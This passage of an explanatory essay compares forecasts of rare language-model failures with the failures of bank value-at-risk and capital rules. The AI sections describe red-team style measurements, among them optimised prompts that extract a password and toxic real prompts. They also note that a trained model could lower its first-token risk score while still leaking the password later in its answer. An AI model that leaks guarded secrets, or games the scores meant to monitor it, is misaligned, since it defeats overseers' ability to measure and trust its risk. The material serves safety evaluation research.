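In all these experiments, the test and deployment queries came from the same source, so the results don't cover changes in what people ask or attackers who adjust their queries after seeing the model's answers. The models date from 2024 and Anthropic has since replaced them, so the measured risks describe systems that few people still use. The forecasts' accuracy may carry over to newer models better than the measured risks do, but those models need their own tests.

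The deployments in the experiments were also at most about three orders of magnitude larger than the test sets, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day is an increase of more than six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to such volumes, but the further a forecast extrapolates, the more it depends on the assumed shape of the tail. In the example above, the straight line gives a probability of 0.71 for the 1-in-2.5-billion query, whereas a shape parameter of −0.25 gives 0.06.

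Jones and colleagues suggest measuring the highest elicitation probability during deployment and using the fitted line to forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. Each forecast would then extrapolate less far than a single forecast made before release, and it would use recent queries. This seems to be the most promising use of the method, but the developer would have to measure elicitation probabilities on live traffic and be willing to stop the deployment.

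### A forecast for reworded requests

Angell and colleagues replaced the single harmful sentence with their importance-sampling estimates of the chance of any harmful answer. They put a random 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests in a test set, and used these to predict how likely the other 70% were to include a query above a given elicitation probability $\tau$. If a share $F(\tau)$ of the test queries is at or below $\tau$, the predicted chance that at least one of $n$ new queries is above it is

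$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

The predictions agreed well with the results on the unseen queries. However, each request had 25 rewordings, so almost every unseen query was a rewording of a request in the test set. The experiment therefore shows that the method can predict the risk from new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting the risk from new requests.

The formula also doesn't extrapolate. The paper discusses extreme value theory, but its calculation uses only the observed distribution of test queries. If one of the roughly 2,300 test queries is above $\tau$, the formula gives a 90% chance that 5,400 new queries will include another. If none is, the formula gives 0%, although by the rule of three that result is still compatible with a 99.9% chance that the new queries will include one. A developer worried about queries worse than any in the test would still need something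 like Jones and colleagues' line, which Angell and colleagues suggest their own estimates could improve.

### Why the line misses

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors of the line come from. They split the difference between the forecast and the highest score in deployment into three parts, plus a remainder that is small for some kinds of tail:

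$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual} = T + C - G$$

Sampling noise makes these forecasts less accurate. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 test queries as the 1-in-1,000 query, but that is only a guess. There is a 5% chance that queries this risky are more common than 1 in 334, and a 5% chance that they are rarer than 1 in 19,500. In the worked example, suppose that the point for the 1-in-100 query is correct and the tail really is straight. The forecast probability for the 1-in-a-million query is 0.26, but the true probability would be 0.73 if the riskiest test query were really a 1-in-334 query, and 0.03 if it were a 1-in-19,500 query. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

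The noise also makes forecasts too high on average. When the deployment is 100 times as large as the test and the tail is perfectly straight, the average forecast is about what would be correct for a deployment 4.6 times as large as the real one. This may partly explain why the forecasts of Jones and colleagues were too low only 34% of the time. The bias isn't a reliable safety margin, because its size changes with the number of points and how far the forecast extrapolates. Schwarzer and Niekum show how to remove it.

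$C$ comes from curvature. The straight line ends up too high if the scores rise more and more slowly towards the rarest queries, and too low if they rise faster and faster. A developer can look for curvature in the test scores, but it is hard to see in ten points, and the tail may start to bend only beyond them.

$G$ arises when the test lacks a rare kind of input that deployment contains. Suppose, as before, that one in ten thousand of the payments agent's invoices comes from a fraudster. A test of 1,000 invoices has a 90% chance of containing no fraudulent ones, while a day's ten million tasks could include up to a thousand of them. If the test contains none, the line describes only ordinary invoices, however well it fits. $G$ can only lower the forecast relative to the actual result, so this error always gives false reassurance.

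Comparing the test data with deployment data may not reveal the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have arbitrarily different worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. One kind of input can be too rare to affect the overall comparison and still cause the worst failure. A limit on how much more common risky inputs are in deployment would be more useful. If inputs that score above any high threshold are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test distribution, the developer can allow for the difference by forecasting for a deployment ten times as large.

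### Real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on 85,601 real prompts from conversations marked as toxic in WildChat, a dataset of conversations with ChatGPT. They tested eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they used 44 prompts to forecast the highest probability, among the prompts in a larger set, of a response that begins with an offensive word.

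All eleven models' forecasts were too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model. The smallest and largest of these shortfalls were both for versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, but across all the models the errors showed no consistent trend with model size.

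These figures may understate how accurate the method is when used carefully. A test of 44 prompts is less than half the size of the smallest test Jones and colleagues used, and the factors come from the least favourable deployment sizes. In another experiment with a similar score on one small model, the forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 and 25,000. Forecasts of some other quantities, such as answer length, were also too high on average.

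Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about a substance from the same instructions, so their test sets were likely to resemble the deployment sets. Real prompts are more varied, and a small sample can easily miss the kind that causes the worst answers. The rate of underestimates may therefore be higher than 34% for a public chatbot.

### Training a model to be predictable

Changing the forecasting method can't help if the test contains no sign of the worst inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. They take large sets of inputs, randomly split each into a small test set and a large deployment set, and use the test set to make a forecast for the deployment set. They then adjust the model to reduce the squared forecast error, and repeat with new splits.

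Training can make a model's failures easier to forecast by making them more likely. In an early experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum instructed a model never to reveal a password, then trained it to make its failures more predictable. The average squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. Their main method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower an input's risk score. An adjustment for one input can still raise the risk of another, so they also measured the risk after training.

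They tested the main method in two artificial settings, both designed so that the original forecast would usually be too low. In the password game, 0.32% of the prompts contained text that an algorithm had optimised to extract the password, so a test of 44 prompts usually included none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually included at least one. On passwords not used in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on average. A typical forecast was wrong by a factor of more than 50 before training and about 2 afterwards. Training the model only to reveal the password less often, or correcting the forecast without changing the model, reduced the squared error by less than a factor of six.

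In the second setting, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and about one layout in 650 contained many traps. The special training reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 14, but simply training the agent to perform better reduced it by a factor of 15. The special training had an advantage only when a statistical correction was also applied to the forecasts, which raised the factors to 52 for the special training and 26 for the simpler training.

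Much of the factor-of-60 gain came from a large change to the model. Training lowered the highest probability of revealing the password by about 40 orders of magnitude, and a developer hardly needs to forecast a risk that small. The forecast error also falls when all the scores become more alike, even if the tail is no straighter. When Schwarzer and Niekum adjusted for this effect in a harder version of the password game, the squared error was about five times larger after training than before. They caution that there are other ways to make the adjustment, and they regard the improvement from more similar scores as real.

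They therefore developed a gentler version that limits how far the scores can move and how much their spread can change. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, with little change to the model's ordinary answers. The typical error, measured in orders of magnitude, fell by roughly half. These reductions are smaller than the factor of 60, but they are better evidence that training can straighten a tail, and some of that evidence comes from real prompts.

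In an earlier attempt on those prompts, the forecasts improved at all four model sizes, but the trained models had stopped giving usable answers, and most of the replies the researchers checked consisted of asterisks. The safeguard against changing the model too much had been measuring the wrong part of its output. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count these runs as evidence that the method works.

The risk score can mislead in a similar way. It covers only the first token of an answer, so a model could lower its score by revealing the password later. To check for this, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer answers from a trained model with 4 billion parameters and found no leaks, compared with 388 from the original model. Even if those answers were independent, the rule of three would only put the leak rate below about 1 in 2,700 answers. The tiny first-token probabilities can't establish a lower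 rate for whole answers.

The largest trained model had 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the method works on leading systems. The method also requires scores for deployment-sized sets of inputs during training. A developer who needs only one forecast might do better to use those sets as a larger test. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the method to be most useful when a developer needs many forecasts from small tests.

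They found that training still helped when the test prompts were milder than the deployment prompts, but the training data in that experiment included the harsher kinds. They haven't tested a kind of input that is missing from both the test and the training data. If fraudsters invented a new trick after the payments agent's release, neither would have included it, and the forecast could be as wrong as before.

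## Why did value-at-risk fail in financial crises?

Forecasts of rare language model failures are too new to have much of a track record, but banks have been estimating tail risk since the early 1990s, when they began to calculate every day how much they could lose on a bad day of trading. This measure, called *value-at-risk* or VaR, is easier to estimate than the Dutch flood risks. It is usually set at a loss that should be exceeded two or three times a year, so a few years of data contain several examples. Even so, banks' VaR estimates were badly wrong in 2007 and 2008, as a hedge fund's had been in 1998.

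VaR is the loss that a portfolio has only a stated small chance of exceeding over a stated period. For a loss $L$ and a confidence level $\alpha$,

$$\mathbb{P}(L > \text{VaR}_\alpha) = 1 - \alpha$$

In an example from Stulz's *Risk Management Failures* (2008), a bank with a one-day 95% VaR of $150 million has a 5% chance of losing more than that the next day, if the estimate is correct.

Before VaR, banks controlled trading risk with a complicated set of separate limits on bond maturities, issuers and option positions. Rowe (2013), in *Risk Management Beyond VaR*, recalls that risk committees kept receiving requests to raise these limits but had no real sense of how much risk the existing ones allowed. VaR put very different trades on one scale that general managers could understand.

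The most common way to calculate value-at-risk (VaR) is *historical simulation*. The bank records how interest rates, share prices and other market factors moved on each of, for example, the past 500 days, and works out what each day's movements would do to the positions it holds now. It ranks the 500 resulting profits and losses, and the fifth-largest loss is roughly the 99% VaR. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied five large American banks, three of which used this method in its standard form. The five banks used data going back between one and five years, about three on average.

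### Counting breaches

Risk managers *backtest* VaR by counting the days on which losses exceeded it. A 99% daily VaR should average 2.5 of these breaches in a year of 250 trading days.

Counting breaches is a fairly imprecise test of a VaR model. If a bank's 99% VaR is correct and the days are independent, the bank has an 8% chance of no breaches in a year and an 11% chance of five or more. If losses exceed VaR on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, it still has a 44% chance of four or fewer.

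At 99.9% confidence, a correct VaR should be breached an average of 0.25 times a year, which gives it a 78% chance of a year without breaches. If breaches are really five times as frequent as claimed, that chance is still 29%, so a year without breaches is only weak evidence that the VaR is correct. Over ten years, a bank with a correct VaR should expect just 2.5 breaches, and by then it would hold different positions in a different market.

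At the end of 2007, Deutsche Bank reported, to the nearest million, that it needed 13,611 million euros of capital to cover its losses in all but one year in 5,000 (99.98% confidence). Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, thinks this figure was accurate to within several billion euros at best. The insurer AIG used similar methods to calculate that it had $15 billion more capital than it required, and then needed a $170 billion government bailout.

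### Long-Term Capital Management

Former Salomon Brothers traders and two future Nobel laureates in economics started the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1994. It typically bought an asset and bet against a similar one with a lower yield, expecting the gap to close. Its investors earned 43% in 1995 and 41% in 1996, but only 17% in 1997. The managers then returned about 36% of the fund's $7.4 billion of capital to investors. They could keep the same trades by borrowing more, which would increase both percentage gains and percentage losses.

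According to *Risk Budgeting*, LTCM told its investors that its results had a standard deviation of $45 million a day and $206 million a month, on capital of $5 billion. The monthly figure is the daily one multiplied by the square root of 21, the number of trading days in a month. That calculation is correct only if one day's result is uncorrelated with the next.

In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its domestic debt, and by mid-September the hedge fund LTCM had lost more than $3.5 billion. Even spread over a whole year, that loss would have been almost five standard deviations by the fund's own figures. Under a normal distribution, a loss that large happens in about one year in two million. The fund eventually lost over 90% of its capital, according to *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The Federal Reserve feared that a rapid sale of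 LTCM's positions would endanger financial markets, so it arranged for private institutions to rescue the fund with $3.65 billion.

Nassim Taleb reports in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that at least two of LTCM's partners called the fund's collapse a ten-standard-deviation event. He uses Bayes' rule to show that such an event is strong evidence against the partners' own model. A normal distribution gives it a probability of about $8\times10^{-24}$. If someone is initially 99.9999% sure that the normal distribution is right, and the alternative is a heavy-tailed distribution that gives the event a probability of one in 10,000, then the event lowers the probability that the normal distribution is right to less than one in ten trillion.

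*Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management* (Jorion, 2000) concludes that the fund severely underestimated its risk because it relied on a short history and concentrated its bets.

### Twenty-five standard deviations

In August 2007, as the American mortgage market was failing, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer David Viniar said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". One of its hedge funds had lost 27% since the start of the year. Commentators described this as a once-in-100,000-years event.

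*How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates how often extreme daily losses would occur if returns followed a normal distribution. A loss of five standard deviations would be expected on one day in about 14,000 years, a loss of eight less than once in the history of the universe, and a loss of 25 once in $1.3\times10^{135}$ years.

Whether a heavier tail would make a practical difference depends on how heavy it is, although Dowd and colleagues say it would make none. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom has a shape parameter of one third, which is within the range that Embrechts and colleagues give for daily stock returns. Under this distribution, a daily loss of 25 standard deviations would occur about once in 300 years. Such a loss is believable on a single day, but not on several days in a row.

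Viniar's standard deviation probably also came from a quieter market. If volatility had risen fivefold, the same loss would be only five of the new standard deviations, and under the t-distribution a loss of that size happens about once every two and a half years.

The previous year's volatility was a poor guide for other investors too. *WARNING* (2010) describes a simulated share-trading strategy that lost about 25% over three days in August 2007. Based on its 2006 volatility, this was a seven-standard-deviation event, with a probability of about one in a trillion. The paper argues that a longer price history would have helped little, because the market itself had changed.

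### Right on average, wrong in the crisis

A quarter has about 63 trading days, so losses should exceed a 99% VaR about 0.6 times a quarter. Risk.net's *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* reports that in the third quarter of 2007 UBS had 16 such breaches, its first since 1998, and Credit Suisse had seven. Other banks reported against a 95% VaR, which should be breached about three times a quarter. Lehman Brothers had three breaches, which was normal, and Goldman had five, which was only slightly high, but Bear Stearns had ten.

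O'Brien and Szerszen, who worked at the Federal Reserve, had confidential daily figures for the five banks they studied. The table shows how often losses exceeded the 99% VaR before and after June 2007. The last column compares the largest amount by which a loss exceeded VaR with the bank's average VaR during the crisis.

| Bank | Breaches before June 2007 | Breaches from June 2007 | Largest excess over VaR, in multiples of average VaR |
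|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% of days | 4.0% of days | 1.1 |
| 2 | none | 10.0% | 38 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 2.2 |
| 4 | none | 5.1% | 26 |
| 5 | (not reported) | 2.7% | 2.7 |

Almost all the breaches came in the crisis, but over the whole period all but one bank had breach rates statistically compatible with 1%. Someone who checked only those overall rates would have found little wrong. The VaR estimates were too high in the calm years, partly because the banks' results included fees and interest that VaR doesn't cover.

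The pattern has continued. *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) found that VaR was again too high after the crisis. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty* reported that American banks had their most breaches since 2021 in the second quarter of 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs. That episode was much milder than the crisis, with two breaches each at Goldman and JP Morgan.

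Historical simulation almost guarantees late warnings. In a window of 750 days, the 99% VaR is roughly the eighth-largest loss. If a calm market suddenly becomes volatile, VaR still reflects the calm period until about eight large losses have occurred. Most of those losses will exceed VaR, and there may be more such breaches if the bank updates its market data only monthly.

Jorion gives a similar example for the American stock market. Its volatility averaged only 0.7% a day from 2004 to 2006, so a bank that used data from 2005 and 2006 would have entered the crisis with a risk estimate that was far too low.

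A bank can instead give recent days more weight. O'Brien and Szerszen tried this with GARCH models, which update their volatility forecast after each day's result. In the crisis these models had fewer breaches than the banks' own VaR, though still too many, and the breaches didn't cluster. But the models overreacted to single large losses, and because they used only each bank's total profit or loss, they couldn't show which positions were risky.

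### When correlations rise

VaR for a whole bank also depends on how its positions move together. For $n$ positions that each have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair, the standard deviation of the total is

$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sigma\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}$$

If a bank holds 100 positions with $1 million of risk each, its total risk is $10 million if they are uncorrelated, $33 million at a correlation of 0.1 and $55 million at 0.3. Rising correlation can therefore increase the bank's risk more than fivefold without any single position becoming riskier.

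LTCM needed a high correlation between the asset it bought in each trade and the one it bet against. At a correlation of 0.99, the pair's standard deviation is 14% of that of either asset alone, and at 0.96 it is 28%. The fund also needed low correlations between different trades, so that losses on one would not coincide with losses on others. According to Stulz, one partner said that correlations they had thought extremely small suddenly became large in August and September 1998.

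Correlations also determined the credit ratings of mortgage securities. A *collateralized debt obligation* (CDO) pools many debts and divides the income into tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses, and the highest loses money only after all the others are wiped out. The top tranche is very safe if defaults are nearly independent, but losses can reach it if house prices fall everywhere and cause many borrowers to default at once. Jorion explains that the rating agencies estimated correlations from a period of rising house prices, and so understated the risk of tranches that they rated AAA.

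### UBS's safest securities

When the crisis began, UBS owned about $50 billion of the highest tranches, called "super senior". It had created many of them itself and kept them because their low yields made them hard to sell. By mid-2008 it had written them down by $21.7 billion, about half of its total write-downs of $42.8 billion.

UBS investigated its own losses, and the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirmed its findings in all relevant respects. UBS admitted that its dependence on VaR had been "inappropriate", according to Risk.net's *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. Jorion reports that the bank's model treated the securities like AAA-rated corporate bonds. Rowe points out that rating agencies had about a century of experience with corporate bonds but only a short history with subprime mortgages, mostly from years of stable or rising house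 prices.

The securities therefore added almost nothing to VaR, and UBS left them out of important internal risk reports. Senior managers saw only the bank's unhedged mortgage positions. Some of the hedges covered just the first 2% to 4% of losses, whereas the write-downs were 43% of the $50 billion. Most of the business lines also had no limit on the face value of such positions, which would have worked regardless of VaR.

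UBS also used stress tests, which calculate the loss in a specified bad scenario. But it had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic, and the market fell further than in any of its tests. The bank also expected that it could sell its mortgage securities quickly if necessary. Even the portfolio it held as a reserve of easily sold assets lost $1.99 billion.

Risk models elsewhere often left out the gap between the price of a bond and the price of insurance against its default. A trader who buys both seems to have no risk if the model assumes their prices move together exactly. In 2008 the prices moved apart, and Jorion says most risk models missed the resulting losses.

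### Profits without measured risk

When a trading desk has a limit on VaR, positions that earn money but add little to VaR are especially attractive. A contract might earn $1 million on most days and lose $100 million on one day in 200. Because the loss happens on only 0.5% of days, the 99% VaR is a profit of $1 million. Selling insurance against rare market crashes has this kind of payoff, and Rowe notes that standard VaR results often don't reveal that traders are doing it.

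Traders can build up underestimated risk without intending to hide it. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that UBS's managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for the sake of bonuses. The managers believed the super senior securities were safe, and the securities paid more than the bank's cost of borrowing. A bank that expands the positions that look profitable for their measured risk will tend to accumulate those whose risk it has underestimated most. In 2007, the managers of UBS's bond business were considering requests for higher limits so that they could keep more of these securities.

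When a bank uses VaR to control trading, traders choose their positions under a VaR limit, and this selection makes VaR less reliable. A model could be accurate for an old portfolio and still be badly wrong for the positions chosen under the limit.

### When everyone sells

Traders also change the market when they act on risk estimates. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) distinguishes *endogenous risk*, which the financial system generates or amplifies, from shocks that originate outside the system.

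Their analogy is London's Millennium Bridge, which started to sway violently on its opening day in June 2000. If a thousand pedestrians walk independently, the chance that they all walk in step is practically zero. But when the bridge moved slightly, everyone adjusted their balance at the same moment, which pushed it further and made them adjust again. With enough people on the bridge, they were almost certain to fall into step eventually. In later tests, the sway increased sharply once more than 156 people were on the bridge.

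Danielsson and Shin argue that LTCM's collapse followed the same logic. The fund's success had attracted imitators, including the trading desks of large banks. When some of them sold, prices moved against the rest. Lenders demanded more collateral from traders who had borrowed heavily, who then had to sell too, and prices moved further. The low volatility before the crisis would have led a statistician to conclude that the trades were safe, but it also encouraged traders to borrow more.

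The stock market crash of October 1987 came before VaR, but it also involved many investors who followed similar rules. Funds with about $100 billion used portfolio insurance, a strategy that sells shares as prices fall. The market fell about 10% in the three trading days before the crash. Under the strategy, the funds needed to sell about $12 billion in response, but they had sold only $4 billion, so a large backlog remained on Monday morning. The Dow Jones fell almost 23% that day.

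VaR limits could also worsen a slump, since falling prices raise measured risk and force banks to sell. *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders* (Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin, 2001) simulated a market in which many traders had such limits. Prices were lower and more volatile than without the limits, and slumps were deeper and longer.

The evidence that this happened in 2007–08 is weaker. O'Brien and Szerszen found that the five banks' VaR estimates rose together, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.82, but slowly, over months. They therefore doubt that VaR limits produced the strong feedback in these theories. Collateral demands and fear could still have caused joint selling.

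A VaR model that reacts slowly to market changes gives late warnings, but it is less likely to make every bank sell in the same week. A faster model, such as GARCH, would have given better forecasts in the crisis, but if all banks had used it to set their limits, they might have changed the market it was forecasting.

### What a large loss proves

Stulz argues that a large loss is not in itself evidence that risk management failed. Suppose LTCM's managers had known in January 1998 that their trades had a 99% chance of earning 25% over the year and a 1% chance of losing 70%. The expected return would have been about 24%, and many investors would have accepted the risk. If the fund had then lost 70%, the risk managers would have made no mistake. The fund's leaders were responsible for deciding whether to take the gamble.

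He adds that if the true chance of the loss had been 25%, the expected return would have been only 1.25%, but that nobody could tell from a single loss which case was true. This is slightly overstated, because the loss is 25 times as likely in the 25% case. Someone who had given that case a 1% probability beforehand should raise it to 20% afterwards, though that is still far from proof. Repeated breaches are much stronger evidence. UBS had 29 in 2007, when it should have had two or three, and Jorion, who defends VaR in general, says this was enough to conclude "decisively" that the bank's system was flawed.

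Jorion also distinguishes three reasons for losses. Sometimes the model is right and the outcome is still bad. American shares fell 38% in 2008, but they had fallen 43% in 1931, so a fund that lost money in proportion to its holdings had no reason to blame its risk model. In other cases the model has gaps that a risk manager could know about, such as a missing risk factor, an outdated volatility estimate or a security matched to the wrong kind of bond. Finally, some losses come from events that almost no one would have included in their scenarios, such as the sudden restrictions on betting against shares in 2008, which ruined many hedging strategies.

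Most of what went wrong at UBS came from gaps that it could have known about. The bank's own analysts were publishing warnings about the subprime market, although they did not expect AAA-rated securities to suffer. Researchers also knew that models of large loan portfolios were very sensitive to their inputs. But knowing about a gap isn't enough to quantify the risk. Stulz points out that no historical data existed on a fall in house prices with so many securitized subprime mortgages outstanding, so any probability would have been partly a matter of judgment. He expects such judgments to get caught up in office politics, because a risk manager who predicts a housing crash has to overrule the bank's property experts.

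### Expected shortfall

Even a perfectly accurate VaR gives no information about the size of the losses beyond it. Risk managers have often described VaR as the worst-case loss, but Rowe suggests calling it "the minimum twice-a-year loss" instead. *Expected shortfall* is the average loss in the worst stated fraction of cases. If losses vary continuously, it is

$$\text{ES}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}[L \mid L > \text{VaR}_\alpha]$$

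The table shows the difference by comparing one contract that loses $100 million on one day in 200 with ten such contracts that lose money independently of one another.

| | 99% VaR | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| One contract | −$1 million (a profit) | $49.5 million |
| Ten contracts | $91 million | about $102 million |

If ten desks each held one contract, each would report no risk under VaR, but the bank as a whole would have a VaR of $91 million. Expected shortfall captures the risk of each contract. It is also lower for the ten together than the sum of their separate figures, as it should be, because the contracts rarely lose money on the same day.

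Expected shortfall and VaR differ more when the tail is heavier. Far out in a power-law tail with shape parameter $\xi$, expected shortfall is about $1/(1-\xi)$ times VaR, which is 1.3 times when $\xi = 0.25$ and twice when $\xi = 0.5$. Expected shortfall, like the mean excess, is infinite when $\xi \geq 1$.

Expected shortfall is harder to estimate than VaR because it depends on the size of the largest losses. Suppose the five worst losses in 500 days were $50 million, $16 million, $13 million, $11 million and $10 million, and the sixth was $9 million. The 99% VaR is about $10 million and the expected shortfall is $20 million. When the worst day drops out of the 500-day window, VaR falls to $9 million and expected shortfall falls to about $12 million.

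Expected shortfall is also harder to test than VaR. A VaR test only counts breaches, and the expected number is the same whatever the shape of the tail. A test of expected shortfall has to compare the average loss on breach days with the forecast, and at the 99% level there are only two or three such days a year. If the tail's shape parameter is one third, measuring the average excess over VaR to within a standard error of 20% takes about 75 breaches, or 30 years of trading. If the parameter is 0.5 or more, the variance is infinite and this calculation no longer works.

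O'Brien and Szerszen estimated expected shortfall for the banks they studied by combining a GARCH model with extreme value theory. Before the crisis, the estimates were close to the average loss on days when losses exceeded VaR, but during the crisis they were too low. Errors in the underlying model also affect expected shortfall. If UBS had calculated it in 2007 while still treating its super senior securities as AAA-rated corporate bonds, those securities would have seemed almost as safe as they did under VaR.

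## What did bank regulators add to risk estimates?

After the 2008 crisis, bank regulators tried to improve banks' risk estimates, but they also added limits that apply whatever those estimates are.

Most of these rules concern a bank's *capital*, which is roughly what its owners have invested in it, including past profits. Capital absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders do. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agrees on international minimums that its members write into national rules. Its first agreement, in 1988, gave each type of asset a *risk weight* between 0 and 100% and required capital of 8% of the weighted total. A bank needed $8 of capital for a $100 company loan weighted at 100%, and none for a government bond weighted at zero.

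Banks could do that calculation with pen and paper, according to *The dog and the frisbee* by Haldane and Madouros (2012), then at the Bank of England. The Committee later let banks use their own models, for trading risks from 1996 and for loans under a 2004 agreement. A large bank's trading model might have several thousand risk factors. A model with 3,000 factors needs about 4.5 million variances and covariances, which the bank might estimate from less than five years of data.

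### Better estimates

*Stressed VaR*, which the Committee added in 2009, applies the market movements of a past year of heavy losses to the positions a bank holds now. A few calm years can't lower it, so it doesn't rise too late, as ordinary VaR did in 2007. But it includes only the kinds of movements that occurred in the chosen year, and like ordinary VaR, it will be wrong if the bank has matched a security to the wrong bond.

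The Committee later replaced VaR with expected shortfall at the 97.5% level. For a normal distribution, this is almost the same as a 99% VaR (2.34 standard deviations versus 2.33). With a heavier tail, the gap is wider, but not always large. For Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, expected shortfall is 11% higher. American regulators had not completed the switch by March 2026, when they included it in the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026).

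In a supervisory *stress test*, the regulator chooses a scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and estimates how much each bank would lose. In the United States, the result helps determine how much capital the bank must hold. Nobody has to estimate how likely the scenario is, and a bank can't reject it as unrealistic, the way UBS rejected harsher assumptions in its own tests. But the estimated losses come from a model, and the test covers only scenarios that somebody thought of.

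US bank stress test results have varied considerably from year to year. In September 2026, the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 to average them over two years and to invite public comment on its scenarios and models annually, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). Averaging makes capital requirements steadier but slower to respond. If a bank's estimated loss doubles, the average rises by only 50% in the first year. Public comment may expose errors in the models, but banks that know more about the models can more easily choose positions whose risk the models underestimate.

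### Limits that don't use the estimate

The *leverage ratio* ignores risk weights. The Basel Committee's *Basel III leverage ratio framework and disclosure requirements* defines it as

$$\text{leverage ratio} = \frac{\text{Tier 1 capital}}{\text{total exposure}} \ge 3\%$$

Tier 1 capital is the kind that absorbs losses most reliably, mainly shareholders' equity. Total exposure includes the bank's assets and some commitments that don't appear on its balance sheet. According to the Bank for International Settlements' summary, *Basel III leverage ratio framework*, the Committee added the ratio because many banks had borrowed too much before the crisis while their risk-weighted ratios looked strong.

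Suppose a bank holds $100 billion of securities and its model gives them an average risk weight of 5%. The risk-weighted total is $5 billion, so the 8% rule requires $0.4 billion of capital. The leverage ratio requires $3 billion. If the securities lose 2% of their value, or $2 billion, a bank with $0.4 billion of capital is insolvent by $1.6 billion, while a bank with $3 billion has $1 billion left.

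The surviving bank is still in trouble because it now has $1 billion of capital for $98 billion of assets, a leverage ratio of about 1%. To get back to 3% without raising new capital, it would have to sell about $65 billion of its assets, which could push prices down for everyone else.

The leverage ratio also doesn't limit how much a bank can lose, unlike the payments agent's exposure bound. It only ensures that the owners' money covers losses up to 3% of the bank's exposures. For UBS's $50 billion of super senior securities, it would have required $1.5 billion, compared with write-downs of $21.7 billion.

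Large-exposure limits are closer to a true exposure bound. They are meant to limit the most a bank could lose if one counterparty, or a group of connected ones, suddenly failed, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Basel Committee Final Standard of Measuring and Controlling Large Exposures*. The limit is 25% of Tier 1 capital, or 15% when both parties are among the world's most important banks, according to BIS's *The treatment of large exposures in the Basel capital standards*. A bank with $3 billion of Tier 1 capital could have at most $750 million at risk with any ordinary counterparty. It would survive losing all of it, but four such losses would use up its capital. The limit also does little about a common shock, because a bank could comply with it while lending to thousands of homeowners whose ability to repay depended on the same housing market.

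A *capital floor* limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement. The bank also calculates the requirement using the regulator's standard risk weights, and must hold at least a stated share of the result. Under the final version of Basel III, agreed in 2017, that share is 72.5%. If the standard weight for the securities in the example were 20%, the standard requirement would be $1.6 billion and the floor $1.16 billion. That is nearly three times the model-based requirement but less than the $2 billion loss. A floor protects against individual banks' models that underestimate risk, but it can't correct a standard weight that is too low.

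Even the leverage ratio depends on how accountants measure capital. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, did not have to subtract unrealised losses on many of its bonds from its regulatory capital. The Federal Reserve's 2026 proposals would require more large banks to count such losses, after a five-year transition.

### Which ratio predicted failure?

Haldane and Madouros compared risk-weighted ratios with leverage ratios at about 100 banks around the world that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis, 37 of them failed, meaning that they needed government intervention or went into resolution (an official procedure for winding up or restructuring a failing bank). Before the crisis, the failed banks' risk-weighted ratios were not significantly different from the survivors', but their leverage ratios were an average of 1.2 percentage points lower,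 which was significant at the 1% level. When a regression included both ratios, only the leverage ratio helped predict failure, even after allowing for differences in economic growth and credit.

They then repeated the comparison on about 8,500 American banks, mostly small, of which 442 had failed since 2007. This time the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio did not at the 10% significance level. One possible reason is that the business of small banks is simple enough for risk weights to describe it well. Another is that American banks already had to meet a leverage requirement, which may have encouraged them to choose riskier assets, and only the risk-weighted ratio would reflect those choices.

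The result for large banks is suggestive, but it is based on 37 failures in one crisis. Those failures weren't independent, because banks had lent to one another and owned similar securities. Government decisions also determined which banks counted as failures.

Later research mostly supports the distinction between large and small banks. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones. In *Taking Uncertainty Seriously*, Aikman and colleagues (2021) also found that simple indicators such as leverage often did better than complex ones for large banks. But their study isn't fully independent confirmation, because Haldane and Madouros had drawn on preliminary work by two of its authors. However, in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, Mariathasan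 and Merrouche (2012) found that the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor for some banks in the 2007–10 crisis.

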